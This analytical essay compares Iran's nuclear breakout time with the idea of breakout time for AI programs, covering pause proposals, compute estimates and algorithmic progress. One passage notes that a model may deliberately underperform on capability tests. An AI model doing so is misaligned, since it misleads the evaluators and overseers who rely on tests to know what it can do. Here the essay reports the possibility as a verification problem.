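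The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the deal, argues in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the deal permitted a massive later expansion, and that the strikes set Iran back more than diplomacy ever did, "at least temporarily". This is true of the centrifuges, since the bombs wrecked machines that the deal had only put into storage. But the deal did more to set back Iran's uranium stockpile. Iran gave up almost all of its enriched uranium under the deal and inspectors weighed the rest, whereas after the strikes nobody could confirm where the 60% material was.

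### What the attackers said about time

Israel and the United States argued in June 2025 that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a nuclear weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program (Murphy, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Reuters, 2026).

The most specific public figures came from Americans. Three days before Israel attacked, General Michael Kurilla, who led US forces in the Middle East, said Iran could produce its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week and enough for ten weapons in three weeks. On June 19 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran could complete a weapon within a couple of weeks of its supreme leader deciding to build one. Kurilla's estimate was only for the material. American intelligence agencies thought a finished bomb would take three to six months,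 according to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Five years earlier the Arms Control Association had warned that people would confuse the time needed to produce the material with the time needed to build a bomb, and that talk of breakout could be used to justify a strike.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was vaguer when he announced the attack, saying Iran could have a weapon within a few months, or perhaps a year. A year was no shorter than the deal's target. In 2015 American intelligence assumed that Iran could enrich the uranium and do the rest of the weapons work in parallel, so a finished bomb was also about a year away. The Obama administration had presented a year as enough time to wait safely, but Netanyahu cited it as a reason to attack. By his account, the difference was that Iran had taken new steps toward turning its uranium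 into weapons.

The public record does not show whether the short breakout time, the alleged weapons work or the loss of inspection mattered most. The short breakout time was probably necessary for the attack, since it made waiting look dangerous. But breakout time had already been about a week since early 2022, and neither country bombed the enrichment plants in 2022, 2023 or 2024, so something else must explain the timing of the attack.

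Israel said it attacked because Iran was working on a weapon, but American intelligence did not publicly support that claim. Another possible explanation is that Israel saw an opportunity. It had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally on Israel's border, and Trump's deadline for a new nuclear agreement had expired the day before.

The IAEA could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants until the bombing began in June 2025, so loss of inspection explains less of the decision to attack than one might expect. The agency had already lost the wider monitoring it had under the nuclear deal, and on June 12 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations, which helped Israel's case. The attack destroyed centrifuges, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the main plants and the uranium, and those inspections had been the attackers' best source of warning.

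### A few months or two years?

Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment plants. Within days, journalists learned of an early American intelligence assessment that the strikes had set the program back only a few months. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", according to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). In early July the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two.

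Later intelligence estimates fell in between. Ynetnews reports that they put the delay at roughly half a year, with the time to a finished bomb rising from about 3–6 months to about 9–12 months.

These estimates differ partly because of politics and partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding halls with thousands of centrifuges could take years, but making one bomb from leftover 60% uranium would take far less time. Enriching enough of that uranium for one bomb would require about 120 more separative work units, which about 130 IR-2m centrifuges could in theory provide in three months. A workshop of that size is easy to hide, so the estimate depends mainly on whether Iran can reach its uranium and whether any good centrifuges survived. Without inspections, analysts have to guess at both.

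Skilled people are even harder to count. Israel killed several leading nuclear scientists, and David Albright, the former inspector, thought this added much uncertainty about whether an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He told Ynetnews that knowledge can't be bombed but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". If he is right, Iran may be further from a bomb than the official estimates suggest, but a calculation based on uranium and centrifuges would not reflect the lost know-how.

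### The deal ends and the war resumes

Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared the deal terminated. The deal had already stopped limiting Iran's nuclear program, so its formal end barely changed Iran's breakout time.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump's objectives that day included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon and destroying Iran's missile industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Some members of Congress asked why the attack was necessary if the key plants no longer existed. Fortune (2026) noted that American leaders sometimes said the war would set back the nuclear program and sometimes said it would prevent a missile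 attack.

The timing of the war fits badly with the idea that a short breakout time leads to war. American intelligence then thought Iran needed about nine months to a year to build a bomb, two or three times as long as before the first strikes. American and Iranian officials both said during 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Perhaps the lack of inspections made that estimate less reassuring, because a government that cannot check a figure of nine months has to consider that the true figure may be three. But the reasons for the war also included Iran's missiles, its other activities in the region and hopes of bringing down its government, which are unrelated to breakout time.

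The intelligence estimate did not change after two months of fighting. The attackers had concentrated on conventional forces, and Brewer thought the uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. In May, the US energy secretary was still calling Iran "frighteningly close" to a weapon, according to a headline in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 5/14/26* (2026).

After a truce in April, negotiators returned to the issue of Iran's uranium. In June the two governments signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched stock and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would have undone years of enrichment and lengthened breakout time more surely than another round of bombing. But fighting resumed on July 8, after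 Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In October Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" cut in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but he didn't make clear how large a cut he meant.

Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that talks through Qatar ended in early November with new proposals but no breakthrough. Iran then told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors could give Iran's enemies facts that would calm them, but Iran may fear that the same facts would help them choose targets.

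Iran also has reasons to keep outsiders unsure how close it is to a bomb. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out* (Stephen N R) reports that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes a shift in Iranian doctrine from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. A latent nuclear power stays close to a bomb and lets others see how close, while an ambiguous one hopes that uncertainty will deter them and so has no use for a breakout time they can calculate.

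On December 1, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, in remarks that Political Wire's *Trump Says He No Longer Wants Iran Deal* (2026) quoted from CBS News. On December 5 he said Washington could wait or take further action. He announced no return to talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*.

### Was the measure at fault?

The deal collapsed for political reasons. Trump withdrew while Iran was observing its limits and breakout time was about a year, and nobody had shown that the calculation was wrong or that Iran was secretly closer to breakout than it implied. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against the measure itself, since even an accurate estimate could not have kept a president in an agreement he had campaigned against or settled a dispute about missiles.

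His complaint about the expiry dates does count against how the negotiators used the measure. They offered a year of warning for ten years, and a rival that expects to face the same adversary in year 13 has reason to give that offer less weight. If it believes its position will only get worse, it may even think the best time to act is while the breakout time is still long.

There is some evidence that the standard helped while it lasted. The best-known sabotage of Iran's program came before the deal, with the Stuxnet computer virus and the killing of scientists from about 2010, and again from 2020, with explosions at Natanz and the killing of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The years when Iran kept to the limits were quieter. The longer breakout time may have made rivals more patient, but Israel may also have held back because it did not want to wreck an agreement that its main ally had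 just signed. Because the longer breakout time and the agreement came together, this one case is not enough to separate their effects.

The one-year standard was tested for less than 28 months, from January 2016 to May 2018, while Iran was within the nuclear deal's limits and all the other parties were still in the deal. Israel, the rival most likely to attack, never joined the deal or accepted that a one-year breakout time was enough.

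## What would breakout time measure in an AI program?

An AI program's breakout time is the time it would need to get from a stated starting point to a stated threshold, with stated resources and at a stated probability. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) could define Iran's one-year standard in a single phrase because the nuclear deal listed the uranium stock and centrifuges Iran could keep, and the IAEA had a figure for the material in a bomb. No agreement sets such terms for AI, so the definition has to include more.

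Some writers on AI already use the term more loosely. Barnett and Scher's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), applies it to any forbidden AI activity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction and wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. In their usage, a country can have separate breakout times for making a chip as good as the H100, building a secret data center and exceeding a permitted level of capability. A country with no advanced chips may have to do all of these in turn, while one with a million chips can go straight to training.

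### The four terms

Breakout time can differ severalfold depending on the threshold chosen. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a leading program at full speed takes 18 months to get from a lower milestone, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to an upper one, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Suppose that program is now six months short of the lower milestone. Its breakout time is six months if its rival fears automated engineering, but 24 months if its rival fears the superhuman scientist. A one-year standard would forbid the program in the first case and permit it with a year to spare in the second. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took the 18-month gap between the milestones from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the numbers are an illustration and not a forecast.

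A cautious rival would probably choose the lower milestone, because a program that has automated its engineering may reach the higher one quickly. But ordinary commercial progress leads straight to the lower milestone, so companies would resist a limit there much more than at the higher one. Barnett and Scher want a red line that other countries can monitor, that both sides have clearly communicated and that matches something they want to prevent. Such a line is hard to find because chips are fairly easy to count but only loosely related to harm, while dangerous capabilities are hard to see from outside.

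The endpoint also affects estimates of delay. Lifland estimated that a 60–90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Part of the gap presumably comes from the choice of endpoint, though the two calculations may differ in other ways.

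*Resources* means everything the program could use, which is more than it uses now. In Gan's scenario, a company going at full speed uses half of its chips for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If it cut off its customers, it could use 95% for building stronger models. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so this would speed up research by about 38%. By the same equations, it would shorten the six months in the example to about four and a half, and the 24 months to 20.

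An estimate must also specify whose chips it counts. Several competing companies own most of the chips that an American program could use, and the government might pool them to move faster. Barnett and Scher list the size of that pool as an open question. It could greatly affect breakout time. In Gan's model, a program six months behind a leader that has stopped needs 12 months to catch up using its own chips, but only 4.4 months if it has as many chips as the leader.

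The starting point is the best set of models and methods that the program could use on the first day, including models that a company uses internally but has not released. It also includes other people's work, since a program can download open-weight models, steal secrets or *distill* a stronger model by training its own on the stronger model's answers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, by leaving them weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. One program's breakout time therefore depends partly on its rival's progress, unlike in the nuclear case, where American enrichment did not add to Iran's stock of uranium.

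Testing a program's models gives only a rough idea of how far along the program is. Barnett and Scher point out that a developer may deliberately make a model do badly on a test, or the model may do so itself, and that researchers don't know how to establish the most a model can do. An inspector with the right instrument can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a test establishes only a minimum for what a model can do.

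The last term is probability. Breakout time at 10% is the time within which the program has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of getting there within three years and a 10% chance within one. Its owner can truthfully say the breakout time is three years, while a nervous rival can say it is one year and also be right. This mattered less for Iran, because most of the uncertainty came from a few known quantities, such as the output of an IR-1. With AI, the two governments could accept the same forecast and still disagree about whether the program met the standard, unless they had also agreed on the probability.

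### A pause at a set distance from danger

A September 2026 proposal applied the design of the Iran deal to an AI pause. It was written quickly to appear well before the Trump–Xi summit.

Other plans for a pause would freeze AI at its current level, forbid models with some dangerous capability, or cap the number of chips a company may own or the computation used in a training run. The author objects that a program could obey such a rule and still be very close to danger. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. The proposal would therefore set the limit by time. Companies could develop AI only up to the level where a skilled and well-funded team would still need long enough to reach dangerous capabilities that others would catch it well before it succeeded.

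The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. It defines the danger as AI that can improve itself without human help "and/or" AI that can help people carry out biological attacks. A program may be much closer to one of these thresholds than to the other. To give the promised warning of both, the standard would have to use whichever the program would reach sooner.

The author asks for more than Iran's one year because estimates of breakout time are uncertain. The author wants to be confident that the *true* breakout time is at least a year, so that slow institutions have time to react, and admits that a year is somewhat arbitrary. The author would rather aim for three years and end up with one than aim for one and end up with four months. This is a sensible way to handle a poor estimate, but it supports only the upper end of the range. Both examples allow for an estimate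 that is three times too long, and with an error that large, a two-year target may leave only eight months.

Meeting the two-year minimum would mean deleting some existing models. The author thinks AI companies are one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, so a freeze at today's level would leave too little time. The author's "gut instinct" is that companies should delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deletion can push the starting point back only as far as the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding that to the one to two years gives 18 to 32 months, so deletion alone would reach the minimum only if the longer estimates are right. Even that range is generous, because engineers can probably rebuild a model faster than they first built it.

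The rest of the time would have to come from limits on chips. In the author's example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allows the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. Iran's limits on uranium and centrifuges involved the same kind of tradeoff, but the enrichment formula gives how much a tighter limit on one offsets a looser limit on the other, while for AI we have to assume it.

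If Gan is right that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, twice as many chips would speed up research by 41%. The two pauses would then be equal only if the weaker model were 41% further from the threshold at the original speed, for example 34 months away instead of 24. On the same assumption, stretching a two-year breakout time to three years by cutting chips alone would require removing 56% of them.

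Under the proposal, the authority running the pause can also tighten the limits. Suppose the rules permit "Model 8", which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, while the best open-weight models are at the level of Model 5. If someone leaks a method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 20%, the authority should strongly consider ordering companies to delete Model 8 and lowering the limit to Model 7. If someone releases an open-weight model above the limit, nobody can recall it, so the authority should reduce the number of chips any one owner may hold. The author calls this a toy example and grants that efficiency and capability don't increase at the same rate.

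The Iran deal's limits were fixed in advance and loosened on a schedule, whereas the AI limits would tighten without warning. Tightening makes technical sense, because fixed limits would gradually stop guaranteeing the promised breakout time as methods improved, but it is harder to accept politically. A company could lose its best product because a stranger published a training method, and a government could be in breach within a week without having done anything. As the best open-weight models caught up with the limit, the authority would also run out of models to delete and could then only cut chips.

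### Catching up and working in secret

Breakout time measures how long a program needs to reach an absolute threshold, such as AI that can improve itself without people. A government may care more about its lead, in which case the relevant measure is catch-up time, which is how long a secretly advancing program needs to reach the level of a rival that has stopped. In Gan's main example, the leader stops at the lower milestone, and a follower six months behind catches up after 12 months. Neither side is then close to a superhuman scientist, so a standard based on the upper milestone would still show plenty of time left even though the leader had lost its whole advantage.

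"Six months behind" is another measure, meaning that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. The follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level because it has fewer resources and, as it closes the gap, has less left to copy.

A covert project cannot use the chips in monitored data centers, so it must rely on chips that inspectors have missed or that the rules leave unmonitored. An agreement would try to keep the number of such chips small. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests allowing no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any unmonitored facility, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices. *Is a pause enforceable* estimates that enforcement would fail if a dangerous training run needed fewer than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though this threshold might be higher if the project actively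 hid its chips. A project that used only unmonitored facilities of the permitted size would need 625 of them to reach 10,000 H100-equivalents.

A covert project, or sneak-out, would normally take longer than an open breakout, but it may give a rival less warning. Suppose a country could reach the threshold in 12 months with all its chips or in 30 months with hidden ones. If inspectors noticed the open breakout after two weeks, their governments would have more than 11 months to respond, compared with two months if they found the hidden project in month 28. An AI standard that covered only declared data centers would miss sneak-out, as the one-year figure for Iran did.

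### Uranium, chips and models

In a breakout calculation, AI chips correspond to centrifuges because they do the work, while a trained model is more like enriched uranium because it stores work already done. Supporters of chip controls often compare the chips themselves with enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and possible to track.

| Part of the calculation | Iran | AI | Main difference |
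|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25 kg of uranium-235 | A stated capability | AI has no agreed quantity or test |
| Machines | Centrifuges | Chips | Companies already own large numbers of chips for ordinary business |
| Stored work | Enriched uranium | Model weights | Anyone with access can copy weights |
| Know-how | Running cascades well | Training methods | A published method helps every program at once |
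| Speed of work | Fairly steady for each machine | Rises as methods and models improve | AI helps to build better AI |

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material. Governments could agree on a similar threshold, such as a score on a set of research tasks, but it would be less useful because no accepted formula converts a program's current score into the months of work left to reach the threshold.

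Governments may not recognise the threshold when a program crosses it. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the test, but some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly had ended. Superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and people might take a long time to agree that it had arrived.

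Inspecting a model's weights does not solve this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a model's inner workings as effectively opaque, so nobody can say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. Copying makes the problem worse. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that remained after Iran shipped some abroad, but a company that deletes a model may still have an equally good copy on a drive in a safe. Barnett and Scher think countries might have to go back to weaker models to lengthen breakout time, but that verifying the deletion of stronger ones appears difficult. This is a serious weakness in the September proposal, which relies on deletion for much of its extra time.

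Private ownership complicates the idea of a *national* breakout time. The Modern War Institute notes that the state isolated the Manhattan Project's scientists, while private companies lead AI development and much recent progress comes from openly shared models. A country with five AI companies has at least five breakout times. The shortest matters most if the companies stay separate, but a merged program could be faster than any of them. A government might sincerely promise restraint without knowing what its own companies have built. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Barnett and Scher argue that any arrangement relying on the threat of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see how far a program has got.

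AI also speeds up its own development. The September proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each pound takes the same work to enrich and having half a bomb's worth does not speed up production of the other half. That is true of quantity but not of enrichment level. When uranium reaches 20% enrichment, about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade is done, so the last stretch is quick for uranium too.

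Gan's scenario has a similar shape. The program spends about 15 of the 18 months on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second half. But the shape of Gan's curve follows largely from an assumption that AI research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones, whereas the shape of the uranium curve follows from physics and anyone can check it. What counts as "80% of the way to dangerous AI" also depends on who drew the scale, while an enrichment level of 20% has a physical meaning. The main difficulty with the analogy is that nobody knows in advance how quick the final stretch of an AI program will be. A quick final stretch is not itself a reason to reject the analogy, because uranium enrichment has one too.

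The chip supply chain is the best argument for the analogy. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on optics from the German company Carl Zeiss. The supply of centrifuge materials is less concentrated, usually with at least one supplier each in the West, China and Russia. Barnett and Scher add that large numbers of AI chips are detectable and easy to count. In these respects, governments could control AI chips more tightly than Iran's centrifuges.

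That control mainly affects future chips. A company that breaks out with chips it already owns doesn't need ASML, at least for the first year. Supply controls would help more against a covert project that still had to acquire its chips, much as monitoring centrifuge parts made it harder for Iran to equip a hidden plant. They would also stop the permitted programs from growing, as long as no country built its own supply chain. But Barnett and Scher warn that better algorithms may greatly reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires. If they do, breakout time would shorten each year even if the number of chips stayed the same.

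## How much of the time can be worked out from chips and algorithms?

Analysts can estimate fairly well how long a known stock of chips would take to train a model of a known size. But they do not know how large a training run is needed to reach the threshold, and the run needed for a given capability shrinks as methods improve. An AI breakout time based on chips is therefore much less certain than Iran's nuclear breakout time was.

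### The training-time formula

The nearest AI equivalent of the enrichment calculation is:

training time = operations required ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

An *operation* is one addition or multiplication. *Utilization* is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization, it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

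Suppose a run requires 10²⁷ operations and the program has 100,000 of these chips. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, so they need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days. With half the chips, or half the utilization, the run would take twice as long.

Those 290 days cover one successful run. A program also needs experiments to choose its methods, time to recover from failed runs, and *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach the raw model to reason and carry out tasks. If experiments take as many operations as the main run, post-training takes half as many and failed runs waste a fifth as many, the program needs 2.7 times the work, or about 780 days on the same chips.

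These proportions are invented, because companies rarely publish the real ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that the first stage of training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on post-training and on data that other models generate, and official counts often miss the compute this takes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, which would give a rival real proportions to work with. Even then, a program could do most of its experiments while still observing a limit on large runs, and have only the final run left when it broke out.

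The number of operations required is the least certain input. Iran needed about 5,000 SWU for a bomb, although the bomb's size is disputed. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce an AI that can improve itself without people, or whether a single run would be enough. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next very large run, due in January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The example is therefore about the size of a leading company's next big run, which may or may not be near the threshold. 100,000 chips could reach the threshold in a month if it takes 10²⁶ operations, but would need almost eight years if it takes 10²⁸.

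### Counting the chips

Large data centers are hard to hide, but how much computing they do is hard to tell from outside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia. The researchers bought satellite images and used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat each building could shed, and so how much power its computers could draw. They left out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The remaining four buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans suggested that buildings were running, though one of the four showed no sign of operation yet.

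The researchers could not tell from the images which chips were inside, so they used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The estimated total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000.

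The top of that range is about four times the bottom, so a run of 10²⁷ operations could take anywhere from seven to 26 months. By comparison, the values experts proposed for the output of an IR-1 centrifuge differed by only a factor of two, and inspectors knew exactly how many centrifuges there were.

The capacity of American sites is uncertain too. Cottier and Bye put the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 14 times Horinger's capacity, which would be 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the same group updated that month, gives 1.5 million. The two figures may refer to different stages of construction.

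ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total compute. One writer added up chip shipments, domestic production, reports of smuggling and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague already knew the first answer and admitted that the second method involved much more guessing.

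The table applies the formula to these figures, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100-equivalent.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low estimate | 36,000 | 26 months |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 12 months |
| The worked example | 100,000 | 290 days |
| Horinger, high estimate | 141,000 | 7 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1–1.5 million | 19–26 days |
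| All the compute available to China | 2.7 million | 11 days |

The last row is unrealistic. Chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, so chips spread across many buildings get much less done than the same number in one place. Most of China's chips are also in use serving customers. But a government in a hurry could interrupt those services and link some of the sites. A rival estimating China's breakout time would therefore need to know how many chips China could make work together, which matters more than whether the total is 2.5 or 3 million.

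The United States has a similar gap between the computing power its AI companies use and what the country could use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May and found that the leading AI developers used less than half of it. A Chinese analyst who counted only OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips would therefore miss most of what the US government could requisition.

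Utilization is also uncertain. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips and are at a disadvantage when they cannot get them. If Huawei's chips ran at 20% utilization instead of 40%, the central estimate for Horinger would rise from one year to two. An "operation" is not a fixed unit either, because a chip's speed depends on numerical precision. Nesov points out that older chips work about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast. An analyst who confuses the two precisions can be wrong by the same factor.

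### Rented and hidden chips

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud services, and concludes that nobody outside the industry knows. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

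Rented chips matter little in an open breakout, because the American government could order their owners to cut off the customer within hours. They matter more in a sneak-out, where the customer could pass for an ordinary business. ChinaTalk argues that cloud companies should have to check who their customers are, because Washington can't otherwise know what China does with the compute it rents.

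National totals are of little use for finding a covert project. The 10,000 H100-equivalents that *Is a pause enforceable* took as the rough limit of enforcement are under 0.4% of China's estimated 2.7 million. If that estimate were 10% too low, the uncounted chips would be enough for 27 projects of that size. Actual errors are probably larger, since tallies of smuggled chips include only smuggling that somebody noticed, and even ordinary data centers are poorly documented. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differed by a factor of 15. They mapped more than 1,000 facilities and got over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. Much of that capacity does ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

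### How many chips could a program add?

New chips are the easiest input to limit. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's trends page. Smaller sites are quicker. Everlyn and colleagues report a build time of 12 months for 100 megawatts in China. The chips operating at Huawei's Horinger site use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), so a new 100-megawatt site with the same equipment would hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a meaningful addition to one large site, but it would increase the national stock by less than 2%.

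Getting enough chips to fill such buildings is also hard. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. For a breakout lasting a year or less, a rival can mostly count the chips that are installed, in storage or going into nearly finished buildings.

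### How fast do better methods shorten the time?

Gains in algorithmic efficiency can change the estimate much faster than construction can. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run that takes 290 days today will take about 48 days on the same chips a year from now.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to compare models that had been scored on different tests. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Because many models had been scored on several of the same tests, they could estimate the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together.

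The next step was to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

C = k ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

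Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it has a large effect. The first LLaMA family gives a saving of 5× a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

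The table shows how these rates change the length of the 290-day run. The last column lists the number of chips that would keep it at 290 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Length of the run a year later | Chips for a 290-day run a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | 290 days | 100,000 |
| 3× | 96 days | 33,000 |
| 6× | 48 days | 17,000 |
| 9× | 32 days | 11,000 |
| 50× | 6 days | 2,000 |

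The top and bottom rows are both unlikely, but even the range from 3× to 9× makes a fixed limit on chips hard to defend. At 6×, keeping this run at 290 days would mean cutting the permitted stock from 100,000 chips to 17,000 after one year and to fewer than 3,000 after two, whereas Iran's limit of 5,060 centrifuges did not have to be cut each year.

A program also gets closer to the threshold while its chips sit idle, as long as someone somewhere keeps improving the methods. If the methods improve sixfold a year, a program that waited ten weeks to start the example run would finish about two weeks earlier than one that started today, because it would use better methods. Idle chips are therefore weak evidence that a program has given up.

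### Would the sixfold rate continue under a limit?

Algorithmic progress would probably slow down if compute stopped growing, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. In experiments with about 10¹⁵ operations, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer was worth as much as a sixfold increase in compute. With 10¹⁷ operations it was worth a 28-fold increase, and researchers extrapolated to 91-fold at the scale of the first Transformer in 2017. Much of that gain would not have appeared without the growth in compute.

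Analysts measured the sixfold rate while training runs were growing rapidly. According to Epoch AI's trends page, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If an agreement held runs at a fixed size, some improvements that help only in larger runs would no longer count. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may depend on scale, but they didn't have enough data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the distortion is small when a company measures its own progress every few months. An outsider working from a trend over several years would be more affected.

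Finding better methods also takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labor to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, halving the chips available for experiments would slow progress by 27%. Gan's assumption about research compute gives nearly the same result, 29%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress depends even more on compute. In their model, algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute, so when compute growth slows, capability growth slows in proportion.

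If finding better methods also depends on chips, a limit on chips would lengthen breakout time in two ways, by slowing both the final run and the search for those methods. The full effect would require everyone to be under the limit, because a single program that kept to it would still benefit from methods that others published or failed to protect. Automated AI research could also speed up the search. AP (2026) reported an independent analysis that found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

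### What Anthropic revealed about Claude

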